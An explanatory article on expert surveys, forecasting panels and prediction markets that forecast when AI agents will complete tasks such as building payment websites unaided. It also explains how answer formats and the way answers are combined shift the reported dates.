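# Expert surveys and prediction markets on when AI agents will complete whole tasks unaided

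## Kinds of forecast about AI agents

Forecasts about AI agents are estimates of when AI systems will carry out whole tasks without help. They come from surveys of researchers, standing panels of experts, forecasting websites and betting markets. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues about the future of AI. One question was about an AI system building a website that takes payments, working from a set of specifications "without more input from humans". The system would have to build everything from scratch, including the pages customers see, the code on the server and a secure connection to a payment service. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the respondents as a group gave this at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028.

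A milestone forecast consists of a task, a date, and the probability that AI will be able to do the task by then. The date and the probability let other people check a forecaster's record once the forecaster has made a few dozen predictions in this form, such as a 50% chance that AI will build websites by 2028. A prediction that AI will "soon" build websites can never turn out wrong because it has no deadline.

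An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Building the payment site requires an agent because the system has to choose a design, write several parts that fit together, run a test payment, notice that the payment failed, and work out which of its earlier decisions caused the failure. By contrast, another item in the same survey was writing short, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. For that item, the system gets a description of what a sorted list is and a few examples, and it produces one small piece of code that a programmer could check in a minute.

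Small error rates add up over a job like that. Suppose the site takes forty steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never catches one, it finishes a working site about 45% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure drops to 13%. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so these figures are too low, but the chance of success still falls as a job gets longer. When a web developer works alongside the system, the developer catches the errors, so a system can be very useful to developers well before it can finish a site "without more input from humans."

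### Four ways of collecting forecasts

The 2023 exercise was a one-off survey, a format in which the organisers write to a large group and the people who reply make up the sample. Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for a questionnaire that they estimated would take about 16 minutes. The payment did not depend on the answers, and respondents would not be rewarded later for accurate forecasts. The survey was broad, though, with around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability per task. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the headline forecast.

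AI Impacts has run its survey more than once, but it draws a new sample each time. If the second sample gives earlier dates than the first, people may have changed their minds, or the second sample may include more people who already expected earlier dates. A panel avoids this ambiguity by asking the same people repeatedly.

The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. In total, 339 experts answered its first three monthly surveys, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for completing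 a full year of surveys and can also win prizes for accuracy. The institute calculates these prizes with proper scoring rules, formulas under which people do best, on average, by stating what they really believe.

LEAP panellists give a probability for each yes-or-no event. For a quantity, such as the best score an AI system will reach on some test, they usually give three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below. The headline figure is typically the "median expert" forecast, which is the middle value when all the experts' 50% answers are ranked.

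Panels are slow to show how the same experts' forecasts change, because they must first repeat a question. LEAP did not repeat a question from its first survey until its eighth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panels also lose members, and the number of experts who finished LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second, though by only 4% between the second and third. If the experts who drop out hold different views from those who stay, the overall forecast can shift even when nobody changes their mind. This problem is milder than in surveys that draw a new sample each time, because the institute can compare each remaining expert's answer with their earlier one.

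Open platforms accept forecasts from anyone, without an invitation. On Metaculus, users sign up, read a question and its resolution criteria (the written rules for settling the question), and enter a forecast. They don't stake money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters compete for places on accuracy leaderboards, for medals, and in some tournaments for cash. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes, so the platform's forecast can reflect a new AI system within days.

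That figure is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus illustrates it with three imaginary forecasters who put an event at 80%, 60% and 20%. When the one at 60% withdraws, the community prediction falls from 60% to 50%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind about the event. One departure hardly matters on a question with hundreds of forecasters, but many questions about AI are narrow and have few forecasters.

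In a prediction market, people trade shares for profit instead of stating a probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while other markets use a virtual currency. A share might pay $1 if an AI agent builds the payment site by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 30 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 45% expects to make 15 cents on each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is below 30% sell. People read the resulting price as a probability.

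The design of the market affects how far to trust that reading. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares two designs. In a continuous double auction, every buyer has to find a seller, which is difficult when few people care about a question. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker always quotes a price and shifts it after each trade, so a lone trader can move the forecast. Under either design, small errors in long-dated prices can last a long time unless the market pays interest on stakes. If a share trades at 10 cents when the true chance is 5%, a trader correcting the price must put up 90 cents on the other side for an expected gain of 5 cents, which is a fair return over a month but a poor one over ten years.

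A bigger prize doesn't always produce a more honest forecast, so ranking the four methods by how much participants stand to gain, from the flat $50 up to the market, may not rank them by honesty. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that forecasters who are paid their proper scores do best by reporting their true beliefs, but that most real contests rank people and reward only those at the top. Suppose a contest has 500 entrants and one prize, and nearly everyone, including you, thinks an event is 60% likely. Saying 60% would give you about the same score as most other entrants, while saying 95% would give you a 60% chance of beating them. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the best performers can push people towards extreme answers in this way. Metaculus reduces this incentive in its tournaments by dividing the prize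 pool according to performance, so that second place also earns a share.

### Reading a median date

A careful forecaster asked about the payment site will spread her probability over many years rather than name a single one. In a made-up example, she gives a 10% chance that the site will be feasible by the end of 2025, 25% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2033. Plotted against time, these probabilities form a rising curve that can be read in two ways. A reader can pick a year and find the probability, such as 25% by the end of 2026, or pick a probability and find the year. The year in which she reaches 50%, here 2028, is her median date.

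The forecaster, whose median date is 2028, thinks the milestone is as likely to come after 2028 as before. People often misreport a median date as the year in which the forecaster expects the event, but she may give 2028 itself only a modest probability, and she gives a 25% chance that the milestone comes after 2033. Its arrival in 2026 or 2034 would not by itself show that she forecast badly. Judging that takes many forecasts. If nearly all of a forecaster's milestones arrive before her median dates, she is setting those dates too late.

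Two forecasters can share a median of 2028 even if one puts half her probability between 2027 and 2029 and the other spreads the same half from 2025 to 2045. Anyone planning for an early arrival needs the date by which a forecaster sees a 10% or 25% chance, which can't be worked out from the median alone. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will never do the task has no median date, because her probability that it will happen by any given year never rises above 40%. To include such people in their averages, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years.

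A group's median date also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose three people put the chance of the payment site being feasible by 2028 at 70%, 50% and 10%. The middle person's median date is 2028, so the method behind LEAP's "median expert" gives 2028. Averaging the three curves, as Grace and colleagues do, gives only a 43% chance by 2028, so the group's median date is later. Both methods are valid, but a gap of a year or two between a survey and a platform may come from how the answers were combined rather than from differences in what the forecasters believe.

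The ranges reported with a median need the same care, because "25%" can mean two things. It may mean that a quarter of the experts put their own median at 2026 or earlier, which measures how much the experts disagree. Or it may mean that a typical expert sees a 25% chance of the milestone by 2026, which measures how unsure that expert is. Experts could all give the same forecast and still each be very unsure.

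### Feasible, demonstrated, in ordinary use

"When will AI build a payment site?" could refer to three different events, and much confusion about AI forecasts comes from mixing them up.

AI Impacts asked when tasks would become feasible. It defined a task as feasible if a lab with resources matching the best in the field could get it working in under a year, should the lab decide to try. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would try. For the survey's broadest question, about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they were instructed to "Think feasibility, not adoption." A task could therefore count as feasible before any system existed that could do it.

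In a demonstration, somebody runs an agent on the specifications without helping it and publishes the outcome, so outsiders can see it. A well-known Metaculus question of this type is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A system that a lab builds but keeps secret would not count.

Other forecasts concern adoption, meaning how many people rely on the technology. LEAP treats this as a separate category from capability. One of its adoption questions concerns the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. The evidence comes from surveys of workers, so a single impressive run by an agent could not settle the question.

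The dates of feasibility, demonstration and adoption can be years apart, even for a modest task like building the payment site. Suppose the task becomes feasible in year 0. A leading lab could now build a system that does it, but its engineers are busy with other work and nobody tries. In year 2, a university group demonstrates it by giving an off-the-shelf agent a written specification and getting back, with no further help, a site that accepts a test payment. Shopkeepers still hire web developers, because they don't know who would pay if the site leaked card numbers and can learn little from one success about how often the agent fails. Insurance, lower prices and a few years of other people's experience persuade them, and by year 7 most new small shops get their sites from agents. Forecasters who answered "year 0", "year 2" and "year 7" may therefore have held the same view of the technology.

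The gaps can also be short. A lab that already sells coding agents has a strong incentive to demonstrate a new ability the week it appears. Assisted use can even come before a demonstration of unaided work. Thousands of developers may be building payment sites with an agent's help, stepping in occasionally, before anyone documents a run in which no person stepped in. Heavy use of agents for some kind of work is therefore weak evidence that they can finish it unaided.

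Of the three, feasibility forecasts are the hardest to check. A successful demonstration in year 2 proves that the task was feasible by then, but not whether it was already feasible in year 0. The absence of a demonstration proves even less, because labs may not have tried the task. So events can confirm a forecast that something will be feasible by 2028, but can hardly ever refute it. Platforms and markets have to resolve their questions, so they mostly ask about demonstrations or measured use instead.

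## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

The payment-site question comes from the third survey in a series. AI Impacts and its academic partners first surveyed AI researchers in the spring of 2016, then asked new samples nearly the same questions in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, so readers can compare researchers' forecasts across seven years. The comparison is less useful for AI agents, because almost all the agent-like tasks were added only in 2023.

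Other teams surveyed AI researchers between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues list, among others, a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues on job losses from AI, and a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, to which 524 of 2,652 invited researchers replied. The comparisons below exclude both because neither is part of the AI Impacts series.

### Who answered

| Round | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
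|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Everyone who published at two conferences in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of those who published at the same two in 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Everyone who published at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

The two original conferences are NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, both leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round. In 2022 the team wrote to only half of the authors because it was sharing its address list with another survey. In 2023 it found about 20,000 addresses, and the 15% response rate excludes the 1,607 that didn't work. Anyone who answered at least one question counts as having replied. In 2023, 95% of those people reached the end, compared with 73% in 2022.

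*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a trial of the $50 payment. AI Impacts offered the money to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing.

Each of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 saw only four tasks, drawn at random, so each task received about 250 estimates. That is far more than in 2016, when some tasks had as few as 24.

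Each respondent also used one of two randomly assigned answer formats throughout. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For the broadest question, the last figure was 40 years, an error from an earlier round that the team kept for consistency. The two formats lead to different dates, and Grace and colleagues combined them with equal weight.

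About 200 respondents, across both formats, gave at least one set of answers in which the probability fell over time, such as 40% within ten years and 30% within twenty. The team threw those answers out because anything feasible within ten years is also feasible within twenty.

Critics have focused on the people who didn't reply, about 85% of those invited in 2023. If those who replied expect faster progress than those who didn't, all the dates are too early. Katja Grace, who led every round, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that a 15% response rate is ordinary. One review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but larger surveys had lower rates, and that pattern implies about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey of AI researchers published in 2025, with a similar size and recruiting method, had a response rate of 4%.

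To judge whether the sample is representative, a comparison by Grace and colleagues is more useful than the response rate. They used public information about people's careers to compare 369 who replied with 589 who didn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did, so the shortage of replies from Asia probably made the survey's forecast dates slightly later. The regional difference was much larger in 2016, when respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

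The shortage of industry researchers may matter more for the agent tasks, because feasibility depends on what the best-resourced labs could build. People inside companies are better placed to know that than most academics.

Critics also suspect that people worried about AI risk, who may expect faster progress, were more likely to take part. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers probably replied at a higher rate. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and just 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. Even if all of them had given the earliest dates in the sample, removing them would shift the median by only about four percentile points. Grace also rejects the suggestion that the results were tilted to please funders, arguing that money for such work was easy to find and that much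 of it went to respondents.

She answers the charge that a small, committed group drove the results fairly well. But she can't establish what the other 85% would have forecast, because there are records of their careers but not of their opinions.

### From single outputs to whole pieces of work

The 2016 questionnaire had 32 tasks, and AI Impacts reused them in the later rounds with small edits. Eight of them concern games. One requires an AI system to beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen, and another requires it to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. Three concern translation, including translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document. Others cover folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay, composing a hit song and writing simple Python code.

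Most of these tasks end in a single product or performance that people can judge immediately, such as a translation, an essay or a game. A few require more, such as one in which AI must prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with the theorems. But none of the 32 tasks contains the phrase "without more input from humans". All seven tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 contain that phrase or a close variant.

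| Task added in 2023 | What the AI system has to do | Even chance of being feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Build payment processing website | Build the front end, back end and secure payments from a set of specifications | By 2028 |
| Finetune LLM | Download an open-source language model and improve its score on a measure chosen beforehand | By 2028 |
| Find and patch security flaw | Do so in an open-source project with over 100,000 users | By 2033 |
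| Replicate ML paper | Repeat a study from a leading machine-learning conference to a set standard | 2035 |
| Install wiring in a house | Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Run ML study and write paper | Investigate a research question and write up a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 |
| Long unsolved math problem | Solve one from a list such as the Millennium Prize problems | 2050 |

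A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and fine-tuning means training an existing model further for some purpose. The four latest dates come from the January 2024 version of the paper, in which Grace and colleagues give them as 12, 17, 19 and 27 years from 2023. For the first three tasks, the table gives a date by which the group's forecast had reached 50%, though it may have reached 50% earlier.

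Six of the seven tasks are work for an AI agent. The seventh, wiring a house, must also be finished without help, but it needs a robot with good hands. The instructions are deliberately brief. For fine-tuning, patching and wiring, the system starts from a one-sentence description of the task, plus, for the wiring, whatever information about the house an electrician would have. It has to work out everything else, including where to look for a security flaw.

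The order of the dates is sensible. Fine-tuning a model takes many steps, but the system passes if the chosen score goes up at all, and a computer can check that automatically. A new study has to satisfy expert reviewers, and respondents gave it a date of 2042. That is seven years after their date for replicating a study, where someone else has already chosen the question, designed the experiment and reported the result. Writing simple Python code, the 2016 item closest to agent work, has the earliest date of all 39 tasks in the 2023 results. As a measure of whether AI can program, it would have been a very poor guide to the dates researchers gave for building a working site or finding a flaw in someone else's software.

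In 2023, researchers gave all but six tasks on the list at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Four of the six were among the seven new tasks: replicating a paper, wiring a house, running a study and solving a famous problem. The other two were proving publishable theorems and working out the laws of physics in a virtual world by experiment.

### Every task and every occupation

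AI Impacts also asked in two ways when machines would be able to do all human work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once "unaided" machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives once people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

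HLMI and the agent tasks both require machines to work unaided, but HLMI is an extreme case because it also includes plumbing, surgery and running a company. An agent that builds payment sites and patches software would satisfy two items on the task list and still fall far short of HLMI.

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI. As a group, they put a 10% chance on HLMI being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, the 774 people who answered put the same chances at 2037 and 2116. The 50% dates are 69 years apart, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing, since machines that can do every task can presumably do the tasks that make up every occupation. The gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022.

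Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the HLMI and FAOL answers differ so much. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The people asked about FAOL had also just given automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought the obstacles to mind. The wording of a question can evidently shift an answer by decades, so neither 2047 nor 2116 can be taken as the date experts expect.

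The HLMI date also seems inconsistent with the dates for individual tasks. The group gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047, but an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematics problem only by 2050. Read literally, "every task" includes that problem. Different people answered the two questions, and HLMI only requires machines to do better than human workers, who hardly ever solve such problems either. Still, a single careful forecaster who saw both questions would probably have noticed the inconsistency.

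### From three answers to one date

The calculation behind each date above is easier to follow with a few actual answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers to the 2023 question about how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability: 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. It also gives answers near the early end of the range (the 15th percentile) and near the late end (the 85th). The table below treats each set of answers as if it came from one person.

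| Imaginary respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance of HLMI within 19 years, from fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 7 | 15 | 95% |
| Middle | 5 | 20 | 50 | 48% |
| Late | 20 | 50 | 100 | 9% |

Three points leave most of the future blank. Nobody in the table gave a probability for year 19, for instance. To fill in the rest, the team fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its cumulative curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, rises, and levels off towards 100%:

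F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a scaling term that makes the total probability 100%. For each person, the team picks the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

For the middle respondent, a curve with k at about 1.6 and θ at about 15.5 years comes within one percentage point of all three stated probabilities. The fits for the early and late respondents are within two points.

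Next, the team averages the curves. After 19 years, the three imaginary people's curves are at 95%, 48% and 9%, which average just over 50%. A year earlier, the average is just under 50%, so the group's median date is about 19 years after the survey, or 2042. In the real 2023 data, with 1,714 people and both answer formats, the average reached 50% after 24 years, in 2047.

The method fits some respondents' answers less well. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the curve passed close to two of a respondent's points and badly missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

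In his reanalysis of the 2023 data, which AI Impacts published in December 2024, Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The group results hardly changed. Bad fits for individuals seem to average out across so many people, so this flaw matters least, even though it looks like the worst one.

Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean had a larger effect. In the three-person example, the mean doesn't reach 80% until year 50 because the late respondent's low probabilities pull it down. The median matches the middle respondent's curve and reaches 80% in year 38. The difference is much larger for FAOL. Many respondents put its probability near zero even for 2100, while many others put it near 100%, and under the original method the combined forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date depends mostly on how many respondents think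 FAOL may never happen, and very little on when the others expect it.

Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he saw them as two versions of one question. His combined forecast has a 20% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original dates for HLMI alone were 2031, 2047 and 2110. He also had a practical reason for pooling, which was that readers were mostly seeing only the HLMI answer, the earlier of two very different answers. Of 20 academic articles citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI.

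That is a good reason to stop quoting 2047 alone, but a weaker reason to quote 2073, because 2073 lies between two contradictory answers and may not describe what either group believes. Adamczewski himself rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and he advises against reducing the survey to one year. He would prefer that people report the 20% and 80% dates.

His remaining change was to show how much respondents disagree. The original charts put a narrow band around the average curve to show how precisely the survey measured that average, but a hasty reader could mistake it for the spread of opinion. On the pooled question, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048.

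Adamczewski ran these checks only on the two questions about all work and on four occupations, so the dates for payment sites and machine-learning papers still come from gamma curves and means. This method probably distorts near dates less than distant ones, because a few very late forecasts can't delay the average as much, but the reanalysis doesn't test that.

### How the dates moved

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
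|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier in the roughly fourteen months before the 2023 round. Over the same two periods, the date for FAOL moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and probably contributed to the change, although the surveys didn't ask people why they held their views.

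The change in who answered probably doesn't explain most of the shift in forecasts, although the 2023 sample came from six venues instead of two. Within that sample, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who hadn't differed by only about three months on the 50% date for HLMI. For FAOL, they differed by about six years, much less than the 48-year shift.

The shift was much smaller for individual tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 had forecasts that moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and 11 had forecasts that moved later, with an average change of 1.0 year earlier. That split is not overwhelming evidence by itself, because if each forecast were equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would move earlier about one time in eighteen. Grace and colleagues also tested each task separately, using the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. Seven of the 32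 forecasts moved by a statistically significant amount, all of them earlier, whereas chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. The overall movement was therefore probably real, but small for most tasks.

Forecasts for a few items moved much earlier. AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for AI to write a New York Times bestseller fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030. Respondents in 2016 had predicted 2049. The expected date for fully automating the job of AI researcher moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

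However, when Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, they found later dates for 15 and earlier dates for only three. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had also moved later. Experts have therefore moved their AI forecasts both earlier and later.

At least two features of the surveys could account for some of the slippage. First, the 2016 figures for single tasks came from small groups, so they were noisy, although noise alone should push dates earlier about as often as later. Second, respondents in 2023 could not give a date before 2023, and AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, even if the team thought that AI could already do it. If the 2016 group had expected a task by 2020 and it became feasible on time, the earliest possible answer in 2023 was "zero years", and the task would be recorded as having moved later. The 2016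 group had expected 20 of its 32 milestones by 2026, so this could partly explain several of the 15.

These changes in forecast dates don't include the seven tasks added in 2023, which had no earlier forecasts. The 2024 survey provided the first comparison for the tasks involving payment sites, security flaws and machine-learning papers.

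## How question wording changes the answers

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents into two halves and asked both about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Both halves read the same definition of HLMI and differed only in the format in which they had to answer. Taken as a group, one half gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible within 17 years, while the other gave it an even chance within 34 years.

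### Given years or given probabilities

The earlier date came from the fixed-probabilities framing, in which respondents gave a number of years for each stated probability. The later date came from the fixed-years framing, in which they gave a probability for each stated number of years. Someone who believes there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years can say so in either format.

The question format probably caused the 17-year gap, because the team assigned respondents to formats at random. This spread optimists, sceptics and industry researchers about evenly across both. The groups could still have become unequal if one format had put more people off or produced more unusable answers. But the team ended up with 875 usable answers in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format, so neither can have lost many more people than the other. The fixed-years format also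 produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the gap is unlikely to be a fluke.

Grace and colleagues don't say why the format matters so much. One possibility, which the survey doesn't test, is that asking for the year in which the probability of HLMI reaches 90% implies that it will get that high. A respondent who doubts this has to write "never" in a box meant for a number, whereas in the fixed-years format she can enter three low percentages.

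The headline date of 2047 therefore depends partly on the even split between formats. The fixed-probabilities format alone would have given a date of about 2040, and the fixed-years format alone about 2057. Two organisations that used different formats could publish dates 17 years apart even if their respondents held the same views.

The format distorts comparisons over time less, because both rounds used both formats. The HLMI date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which is less than the 17-year gap between formats, but the movement also appears within a single format. Among people who were given fixed probabilities, the average wait for an even chance of HLMI, leaving out the most extreme answers, fell by about 12 years, with a margin of error of about five years either way. Researchers' expectations did move, though the survey leaves unclear whether the new date is nearer 2040 or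 2057.

### Tasks and occupations

A much larger gap separates the 50% dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labor, or FAOL (2116). HLMI covers every task, while FAOL covers every occupation. Differences between respondents probably didn't cause the gap, because AI Impacts gave most of its questions to random subsets of them. But the two questions differed in several ways, any of which might have pushed the dates apart.

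Someone who fears a world war might reasonably give a later date for FAOL, because only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain most of the gap. According to Adamczewski, the original HLMI forecast reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. Suppose the people asked about FAOL expected the same, but also allowed for a disaster that would end progress for good. They would have to put the chance of such a disaster at nearly 40% to lower the 2110 figure from 80% to 50%. Even if the disaster struck at once, they would still give FAOL a 12% chance by 2031, but the actual FAOL forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2037.

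The questions about particular jobs that came just before FAOL may have mattered more. People asked about HLMI did not get these questions. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Many of these AI researchers had therefore just been thinking about work close to their own and why it would be hard to automate.

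Respondents may also picture different things when they read the two wordings. "Every task" can suggest a long list of separate, well-defined pieces of work, like the items in the rest of the survey, while an occupation suggests a person who deals with clients, notices what needs doing and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

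The survey can't separate these explanations, because the word "occupation" always appeared with the questions about jobs and without the instruction about science. Separating them would take another experiment like the one on answer formats, with some people randomly assigned to get the FAOL question with the instruction about science and others to get it without the questions about jobs beforehand.

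The 2023 dates are inconsistent as a single forecast. Grace and colleagues order the milestones by their 50% dates, and the long-standing mathematics problem and the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher all come after HLMI. But by the time HLMI arrived, machines would be able to do every task in surgery and AI research.

For the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher, this contradiction appears only when a reader compares their dates with those for HLMI, which came from a different question. The same respondents dated these two jobs and then FAOL, and as a group they put all four jobs in the survey before FAOL, as logic requires. The order of the agent tasks relative to one another is more reliable than the order of any one task relative to HLMI, because AI Impacts asked about all the tasks in the same form.

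AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. An area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would cover the whole distance in twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because each projection concerns a single area and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything. The projections also assume a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

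### Percentages and odds

Wording can have far larger effects when people are estimating very small probabilities. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, reports that people who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000.

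This is evidence about how people answer questions, not about how likely extinction is. It also doesn't isolate one cause, because both the answer format and the examples changed. The examples may have given people a sense of scale they lacked. Asking for a percentage may also lead people to give whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100.

Forecasts of agent milestones can't show an effect this large, because most of the probabilities are well above zero. A co-author on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) argued similarly in reply to Bouchard that measuring very low probabilities is a separate problem. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training with numbers may make them less susceptible than the public, though they didn't test this. Agent forecasts can still depend heavily on the question's format when people hold their views loosely.

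### A share of votes reported as a probability

Bouchard mainly criticised a LEAP question about the general pace of AI progress. The institute showed panellists three scenarios for the end of 2030, each covering work from software to novels to housework. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform AI.

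Panellists then forecast what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The institute plans to settle the question by polling the panel that month. The average forecasts were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave of the world being closest to each scenario.

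A forecast share of votes is not a probability, as a made-up panellist can illustrate. She thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it comes, she expects 85% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to pick "rapid" anyway, because people disagree about what AI can do. Weighting the two shares by her probabilities gives

0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%.

A colleague of hers is certain that progress won't be rapid, but he expects 29% of the panel to be easily impressed, so he gives the same answer. It would be wrong to report that either of them saw a 29% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is quite different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

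The expected share equals the probability if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right. The made-up panellist would then expect a share of 100% with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise, which averages 20%. That condition might nearly hold for a question such as whether a volcano has erupted, but it is unlikely to hold for three vaguely described scenarios of AI progress.

Her best answer also depends on how the institute calculates prizes. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, she should give the weighted average of 29%. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should give 15%, because that is the share she expects in the likelier case. The pseudonymous writer titotal says in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) that the institute uses squared errors, but points out that hardly anyone works out the best answer under the scoring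 rule in the middle of a long survey.

titotal found three descriptions of the same result in the original paper. Panellists had forecast a share of votes, but in a footnote the researchers described the answers as the probability that panellists would choose a scenario, and in the main text as the probability of the scenario itself. titotal argues that if the researchers mixed these up, many respondents probably did too, because the question was three and a half pages long and didn't end with a reminder of what to forecast. David Mathers, one of the forecasters who answered, said he had misread the question as asking which scenario would get the most votes.

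The misreadings are the most serious part of the criticism. The institute can correct its description of the question, but it can't tell which panellists forecast a share and which gave their own probability of rapid progress. The 23% may combine both kinds of answer.

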